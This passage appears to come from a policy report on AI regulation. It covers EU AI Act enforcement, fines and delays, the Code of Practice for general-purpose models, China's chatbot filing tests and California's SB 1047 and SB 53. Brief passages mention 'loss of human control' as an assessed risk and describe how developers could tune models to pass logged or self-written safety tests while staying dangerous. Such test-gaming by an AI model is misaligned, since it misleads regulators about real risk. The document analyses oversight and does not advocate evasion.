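Suppose the CV-screening tool is on sale, and several women over 50 complain that it rejects them whatever their qualifications. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The company must report serious incidents, which include deaths, injuries and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It normally has 15 days after learning of an incident, but ten if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

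The authority can begin by demanding the documentation and the data used to train and test the tool. Under Article 74, the company must give it full access to both, remotely if necessary. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that tests and documents are not enough. The article does not mention the trained model's parameters, which a notified body can ask to see. If the company built its tool on another developer's general-purpose model, it may not have all the information the authority needs. The authority can then ask the AI Office to get it from the developer.

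Under Article 79, if the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. Its investigators might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and sex and compare the scores. They could also check whether the company ran the tests described in its documentation.

An authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct the tool, withdraw it or recall it. Any correction has to cover every copy the company has supplied in the EU. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days and may be shorter under other product laws. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first give the company at least ten working days to respond. A company can add a warning or switch off a feature in 15 working days, but it may struggle to collect better data,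 retrain a model and test it again. If the flaw is serious, the company will often have to take the tool off the market until a new version is ready.

If the company does not do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict, ban, withdraw or recall the tool on its own territory. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which starts a review at EU level. Suppose the authority issues its order on 1 March 2028 and the company ignores it. The deadline expires on 22 March at the latest, and the authority bans the tool and notifies the others that day. They have three months to object. If nobody has objected by 22 June, the ban counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the tool. If another country or the Commission objects, the Commission has until 22 September to decide whether the ban was justified. If it upholds the ban, every member state must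 act against the tool. Otherwise, the first country must lift its ban.

For practices that Article 5 prohibits, the period for objections shrinks to 30 days and the Commission must decide within 60. In either case, a single national authority can trigger a product's removal from the whole EU. Italy's emergency order against ChatGPT, by contrast, applied only to people in Italy, and other countries had no duty to follow it.

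Three further procedures cover situations that Article 79 does not handle well:

- Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. It can order the provider to comply, and if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it faces a fine.
- Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The company then has to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure was justified.
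- Under Article 83, an authority can act on missing paperwork alone, such as an absent declaration, registration or technical file. If the provider does not fix the problem, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Under Article 82, a company cannot defend a harmful product simply by showing that it followed the rules, which partly makes up for the weakness of self-assessment. Under Article 83, the authority can take a product off the market solely because the company cannot produce the documentation, without proving any danger.

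The Omnibus made the AI Office, rather than national authorities, exclusively responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority supervises the CV tool if a small company builds it on someone else's model, but the AI Office supervises a similar tool that the model's developer sells under its own name. The AI Office also supervises ChatGPT, so a national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaching the AI Act has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office has the powers of a national authority over these systems, and some extra ones. It can make a company's promises legally binding, and it can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company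 ignores an order.

### Fines

Article 99 sets three maximum fines, which Eduverse summarises.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices under Article 5 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

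The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat bigger firms, except for prohibited practices. A group with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €60 million for selling a CV tool that breaks the high-risk rules. A start-up with €4 million in turnover would face at most €120,000 for the same breach.

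These limits protect start-ups from ruin, but they recreate the problem in Shavell's model, because a fine may be far smaller than the harm from a popular tool. The threat of having to withdraw the tool matters more to such a company, which would lose its main source of income. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated, so most fines should be well below the maximum. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which matters because police forces and welfare agencies use some of the riskiest systems.

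### Military and national-security systems

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). The powers described so far therefore do not apply to an AI system that selects targets for an army, even if it often fails.

The Act covers police work, which it does not treat as national security. A facial recognition system that the police use to investigate burglaries has to meet the high-risk requirements, though its entry in the EU database is hidden from the public. If an intelligence agency uses the same software only to look for foreign spies, that use falls outside the Act. Because the exclusion is limited by the word "exclusively", a company cannot escape the rules for a civilian product by also selling it to an army. But the Act leaves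 the member states' powers over national security untouched, so governments have some room to classify borderline uses as national security.

### The high-risk rules move to 2027 and 2028

The requirements for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the requirements by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that older EU laws cover, such as medical devices and toys, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

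The recitals (explanatory notes) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two main reasons for the delay. The harmonised standards were late, as were the specifications and guidance that might have replaced them. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies and authorise notified bodies. They should have named these authorities by 2 August 2025. The regulation does not give the number that had done so by July 2026, but it cites their lateness as a threat to applying the rules effectively.

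The case for delay is strongest for biometric systems. Without standards or specifications, their providers have to use a notified body, and a notified body needs an authority to authorise it. In a country that had set up neither, a company could have been legally required to obtain a certificate that nobody there could issue, though it could have tried a notified body in another country, if one existed. The case is weaker for the CV-screening tool, whose provider can assess itself with or without standards. That provider would have faced cost and uncertainty, because it would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data meant and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

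The main objection to the delay is that companies are putting more AI systems into use before the EU's requirements for releasing them apply. Job applicants, students and others whom these systems assess bear the consequences, though they had no part in causing the delay. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either apply the rules without them or postpone the rules a second time.

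The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. The European Union made clear that one lawfully supplied unit exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that launches its CV tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that launches a month later needs one. This gives companies a reason to release early. Most AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption in time, but the risk of losing it may discourage providers from making major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

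The procedure for ordering corrections and withdrawals was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Authorities can already use it against prohibited practices, or against a provider that fails to disclose that its chatbot is AI. But the delay covers both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, so a biased CV-screening tool cannot break the Act's high-risk rules before December 2027. An applicant it rejects before then will have to rely on older data protection and discrimination laws.

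## The EU's powers over general-purpose models, written 2023 to 2025

The CV-screening tool suits the AI Act's original design because it has a single purpose, which lawmakers could classify as high-risk in advance. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, did not fit this design because OpenAI had not built the underlying model for any one purpose. The model could screen a CV, write a poem or explain a chemical process. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on such models, and it would have placed most duties on companies like the small one that built the medical chatbot, which cannot retrain the model it pays for or inspect its training data.

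In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of general-purpose models. That autumn France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European developers, and argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise reached in December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable, and left much of the detail to a code of practice that experts would write later. These rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the Act. Only the Commission can enforce them, and it entrusts the work to its AI Office, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

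### Which models face the heavier duties

The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text (*General FAQ*). The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale through products built on the model.

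Nobody can measure that directly, so Article 51 relies on a proxy. If training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model is among the most capable. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations, *C*, is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it. The European Commission has put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions of euros.

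A developer can calculate whether a model will cross the threshold before running any tests. But the threshold becomes outdated as companies buy more chips every year. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on model safety assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the heavier duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it, which Article 51 allows without a new law.

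The compute threshold can also miss a dangerous model whose developer found a way to train it with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include its capabilities and number of users.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to Recital 112, companies allocate computing power well before they use it, so a developer that commits enough chips in January to cross the threshold in April should notify the Commission in January. If it doesn't and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

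The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer carries the burden of proof, and if its arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the heavier duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

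None of this gives the Commission a say in the release. A developer needs no licence or certificate, and the law sets no waiting period, so it can notify the Commission in January, hear nothing and launch in May. The maker of the CV tool must complete a formal conformity assessment and sign a declaration before selling it, but the developer of a much more powerful model has no equivalent document to sign. A developer that launches without doing the safety work the Act requires breaks the law, but the Commission would have to establish that afterwards.

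### What every developer must do, and what a few must add

Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
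- publish a summary of the training data.

These duties mostly involve paperwork. The second responds to the problem that ChatGPT exposed, because it gives the maker of the medical chatbot a legal right to know what the underlying model can and cannot do. Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, so that the AI Office has a contact there. Developers that publish their weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

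Article 55 contains the heavier duties, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the model secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model was ready for release.

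### The Code leaves the decision to the developer

Article 56 provides for a Code of Practice to fill this gap. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), matters most for controlling releases. It sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk.

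A signatory first writes a framework, a document that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. Before each release, it identifies the risks, analyses each one with tests and estimates, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

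For each danger, the company defines measurable tiers of capability. For biological weapons, it might put a model in tier 1 if the model only repeats textbook knowledge, in tier 2 if it saves a trained biologist weeks of work, and in tier 3 if it could guide a beginner through the whole process. The company also says in advance which safeguards each tier requires. If tests place a new model in tier 2, the company might add filters for dangerous questions and test again. It has to leave a safety margin because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do and users may find a way round the filters.

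A company that has signed the Code can proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. But the company itself defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Two signatories could set different limits for the same danger, and the one with the looser limit could launch sooner. The Code restrains this discretion by requiring the company to justify its criteria in writing and, normally, to bring in independent evaluators before release. The company can skip the evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

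In a model report, the company tells the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what would change its mind, how it made the decision and what the tests found, with samples of the model's answers. The report is due by the time of release, which leaves the AI Office no time to study it beforehand. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its main justification.

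A signatory that plans to launch its first such model on Monday 1 March 2027 must finalise its framework by 15 February and give the AI Office a copy within five business days, by 22 February. Officials can then spend a week reading about the company's procedures before the launch. The full report on the model itself could arrive as late as 22 March, three weeks after the model's public launch.

After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. It must update the report before launching a deliberate change that materially affects the risk assessment, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It must report serious incidents on much the same timetable as the makers of high-risk systems, and serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including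 the one with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the code of practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 signatories. The list includes Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI, but also many companies whose models are probably too small for the safety chapter to matter to them. Elon Musk's company xAI called the copyright rules overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

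Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Under Article 53, it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also expect more requests for information than signatories receive, and has to answer them in more detail. This could burden Meta, but the company also remains free to argue that a different safety process is good enough.

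Sources differ on how much legal protection a company gets by signing the Code. CSET describes it as a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. But Article 53 reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, and the Code is not a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can use the Code to argue that it complies, and the Commission has to consider its commitments when setting a fine, but the Commission can still find that a company broke the law even though it followed the Code.

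### From an expert alert to access to the model

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The Commission has said it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", so a company will usually hear from the AI Office before it receives a formal demand.

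If biologists reported that a newly released model gave them detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, a risk its developer had judged acceptable, the AI Office might learn of this from the panel of 60 independent experts who advise it. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 experts if the panel is full. The panel must explain the facts and its reasons. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can also act without one.

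Article 89 also lets companies that build on a model complain that its provider has broken the rules. The maker of the medical chatbot could complain if the large developer refused to explain the model's limits, though it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91, which has the lowest threshold. Without having to suspect a breach, the Commission can ask for the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. In the virus case, the Commission could ask for all the developer's tests on biology, including any left out of its model report. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.

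The AI Office may not be able to settle the question from documents alone, because the developer may never have run the right test. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has obtained is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

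The article mentions access through an API and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the weights and for access to the computers that host the model, and demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is broader than the access national authorities have to the CV tool under Article 74.

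The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and might train the model to answer them safely, while leaving it just as dangerous when someone phrases them differently. The regulation also requires the developer to remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation, such as a slow connection or a cap on the number of questions.

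Finding suitable experts may be harder than getting access. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a developer in at least the past 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, which have agreed to assess OpenAI's models, have the right skills, but that work could count against them if the Commission wanted to evaluate an OpenAI model.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

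Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it at EU level;
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

Oddly, the first kind of measure covers the paperwork duties but not the safety duties in Article 55. If a developer skips its adversarial testing, the Commission cannot use this part of the article to request it. The Commission would have to either evaluate the model and establish a serious concern, request a restriction, or impose a fine.

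The Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a filter on virus-related questions, but the article sets no specific threshold for removing the whole model from the market. Read literally, the article makes a withdrawal easier to justify than a filter. The EU courts are unlikely to accept that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. In practice, the Commission would want strong evidence from an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal.

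All three measures are "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses one. When California suspended Cruise's permits, any further driverless trip the company made in the state was unlawful. A developer that ignores a request to withdraw its model also breaks the law, but Article 93 does not let the Commission block the service or seize the servers. The fine therefore has to be large enough to make the company comply.

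The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. These measures come closest to a pre-release gate, because the Commission can order them before it opens formal proceedings, and they can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use them only if there is an apparent infringement of the Act and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer that announced a launch date without having done any safety testing might meet that test. How far the Act covers models that nobody outside the company can use yet became a separate dispute in 2026.

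A developer that received such an order would have some arguments to make in court. Articles 92 and 101 authorise the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but neither mentions interim bans, so a judge might decide that the Commission gave itself a power that lawmakers had not granted. Article 101 also does not list the breach of an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the company for the underlying infringement.

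Many cases may end in a settlement. Before it requests access or measures, the AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make those promises binding and declare no grounds for further action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour to end an investigation. The developer of the virus-literate model might promise stronger filters and quarterly tests by outside biologists. It would avoid a public finding that it broke the law, and the Commission would get the changes without years of litigation. If the developer breaks its promises or the safeguards do not work, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

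### The developer's rights

Article 94 gives model providers the same basic protections that manufacturers have under the EU's general regulation on product inspections. The authority must hear the company before imposing a measure, state the exact grounds for it, and tell the company how to appeal.

A fine requires a longer procedure. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the company, which has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company names in advance, can normally see the whole file unredacted if they agree to keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, and a court case pauses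 it.

The company can then challenge the fine in the EU Court of Justice, which under Article 101 may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges can therefore replace the Commission's figure with their own, which goes beyond the usual review of whether a decision was lawful. A company can also challenge a request to withdraw its model. Under general EU law, the request stays in force unless the judges suspend it, so the company would normally have to keep the model off the market while it waited for a ruling.

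### How large the fines can be

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine, and in each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently:

- it infringed the relevant rules of the Act;
- it "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information", or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- it failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- it did not give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

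The article allows fines on all four grounds "not exceeding 3 % of their annual total worldwide turnover" in the previous financial year or €15 million, "whichever is higher". Secondary accounts disagree about the maximum for the second and fourth grounds. Christoph gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access. That lower tier belongs to Article 99, as the table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, and applies to misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies. If it also applied to refusing access, a developer that expected its model to fail a test would do better to refuse.

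The maximum fine is therefore

*F* = max(0.03 × *T*, €15 million),

where *T* is the company's worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, and that is its limit. The two parts of the formula are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

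The law sets no lower maximum fine for small developers that breach the rules on models. The start-up that would face at most €120,000 over an unlawful CV tool could face €15 million under these rules, nearly four times its turnover. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to fine the start-up that much.

Whether such fines deter anyone depends on what a company gains from a breach and how likely it is to pay. If it cares only about money, it will break a rule when its gain, *G*, exceeds the chance of punishment, *p*, multiplied by the fine:

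*G* > *p* × *F*.

With a 30% chance of punishment, the maximum fine deters gains of up to 0.3 × €15 million = €4.5 million for the smaller company and 0.3 × €600 million = €180 million for the larger one. If launching three months before a rival were worth €300 million to the larger company, it could skip the safety work, risk the maximum fine and still expect to profit. At the same 30% chance, the fine would have to be at least €1 billion, or 5% of the company's turnover, to remove the incentive.

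These figures probably overstate the deterrent. The calculation assumes that the Commission always imposes the maximum fine, that the Court upholds it and that the company pays at once. If the typical fine were half the maximum, it would deter the larger company only from violations that gain it less than €90 million. The limit on fines also caps the expected penalty, as a company's assets do in Shavell's model.

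The threat of withdrawal, by contrast, would raise the larger company's expected loss. An added 30% chance of losing €400 million in profit while its model was off the market would increase that loss from €180 million to €300 million. The company would also lose customers to competitors, as Cruise did.

The EU's other digital laws allow larger fines. The GDPR's highest limit is 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, allows up to 6%.

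| Law | Maximum fine at €200 million turnover | Maximum fine at €20 billion turnover | Largest gain deterred at €20 billion turnover, with a 30% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million | €600 million | €180 million |
| GDPR | €20 million | €800 million | €240 million |
| Digital Services Act | €12 million | €1.2 billion | €360 million |

The Commission itself imposes the fines under the rules on models, an advantage not shown in the table. Christoph notes that this avoids the delays and inconsistencies of 27 national data protection systems. The Garante lost its €15 million fine against OpenAI because jurisdiction over the case had passed to Ireland. A developer cannot make that argument against the Commission, because no national authority shares its power over models.

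Central enforcement can still be slow. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, that December. Two years later, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

The chance of punishment also depends on how many capable people the AI Office can employ. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 staff in its AI safety unit alone, and recommended salaries high enough to compete for technical experts, as the British government had offered. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the simple calculation above, raising the chance of punishment from 30% to 60% would deter as much as doubling the maximum fine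 to the level in the Digital Services Act. The Commission could raise the chance of punishment without changing the law.

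## China requires filing before release, US states require disclosure, 2023 to 2025

In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model decides when to launch it. Since 2023, China has required companies to file public chatbots with the internet regulator, and a company cannot launch its chatbot until the regulator accepts the filing. California's legislature voted in 2024 to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 the state passed a law that instead requires large developers to publish how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

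### How a chatbot gets permission in China

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and oversees online censorship, proposed rules for AI that generates text, images, audio or video. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, would have required a security assessment before a company used generative AI in any service to the public.

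The final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, narrowed this requirement. Article 17 requires the assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning services that could influence public opinion or help people organise. Almost any chatbot open to the public could do that, so the change exempted fewer products than it seems to.

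The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and private use are exempt. A bank can build an assistant for its own staff without filing it, and a developer can train a model and use it internally, however capable it is. Because the Measures regulate services, they also do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes model weights for others to run.

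A filing usually goes through four steps:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and details of its training data.
3. Provincial officials check the file and put their own questions to the model.
4. The CAC in Beijing decides whether to accept the filing, and adds accepted services to a public list.

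China's filing system works much like a licence, because a company must wait for an answer before release rather than merely notify the authorities. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot only to invited users from March 2023 until 31 August, when the first approvals let it and several competitors open to everyone. A company that builds on an already approved model needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

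The CAC counted 302 accepted services at the end of 2024, 346 by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November 2025. The requirement has therefore not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots in large numbers. The totals do not include rejected or abandoned filings, so they cannot show how strict the CAC is.

Chinese authorities keep their powers after a launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, available in AGORA, require a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, correct the problem by means such as further training of the model, and report it. Italy, by contrast, had not required OpenAI to retrain its model. Chinese officials can also inspect providers, suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, and have foreign services blocked.

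### What the Chinese test measures

Until late 2025, companies tested their models against a technical document from February 2024, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A full national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which all offer AI models, helped draft it. The standard sets three numerical tests of a model's answers.

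| Test | Questions the company prepares | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 or more | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 or more | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 or more | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

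Without the third test, a developer could easily pass the other two by training its model to refuse every question that touches on politics. The questions that the model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health, so the model has to discuss them without producing content that the authorities prohibit.

The list of 31 risks mostly concerns content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or violations of people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate answers and useless answers, count only in sensitive services such as medical advice.

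No item on the list specifically covers models that help people build weapons, help them hack or evade human control. Broad items such as "other content prohibited by laws" could cover some dangerous answers, but a company can pass without measuring how much its model would help someone grow a virus. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess that kind of danger.

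The tests also leave room for error. A model can pass with 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000. Chance matters as well, because the standard error of a pass rate *p* measured on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

or about one percentage point here. A model that answers safely 89% of the time has roughly a one in six chance of reaching 90% on any one sample. The company also writes the questions itself. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, so a model may do better on questions like these than on new ones. Monthly updates to the questions and the officials' own tests reduce this problem.

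After a major update, the company must repeat the assessment in-house and keep a record, but the standard does not itself require a new filing. For models that run on a user's phone or computer, the company must activate the service through official channels, include a content filter and send security updates. These rules give the company some control over copies on users' devices, but not over weights that people download and run with their own software.

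The standard is formally voluntary, but companies need to satisfy it when they file. CSET, which published an English translation, considers it unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in Chinese AI. Outside the filing system, providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a new article on AI took effect in January 2026.

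### California's attempt to ban dangerous releases

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 addressed the dangers missing from China's list. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and over $100 million worth of computing power. Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft of the weights and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

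The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred the developer from using such a model internally for anything other than training, testing or legal compliance. The developer would have judged the risk, and no agency would have approved models in advance. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release, but would have had to persuade the judge that the risk was unreasonable.

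To inform that decision, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million.

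Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that leading developers had already promised to test for such dangers, and that a law would require them to keep that promise when competition made testing inconvenient. Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause also supports the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Opponents objected that there were no agreed tests for deciding when a catastrophic risk was "unreasonable", so a developer could not know in advance whether a release was legal. They also feared that developers would stop publishing weights, because the ban took account of harm from versions that other people had modified. Many thought the law should regulate harmful uses instead of models, and that Congress should write it.

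The lack of agreed tests was a problem, but courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care with a new technology. The objection about weights is harder to answer because it is right about what the bill would have done. If strangers can remove the safeguards from a published model, a developer that takes the ban seriously will publish less. Whether that is good or bad depends on how dangerous the model is.

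Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. These objections are a reason to add rules for other models, but they do not explain why the largest should be exempt from the bill's ban. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations.

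### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million four main duties:

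- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role;
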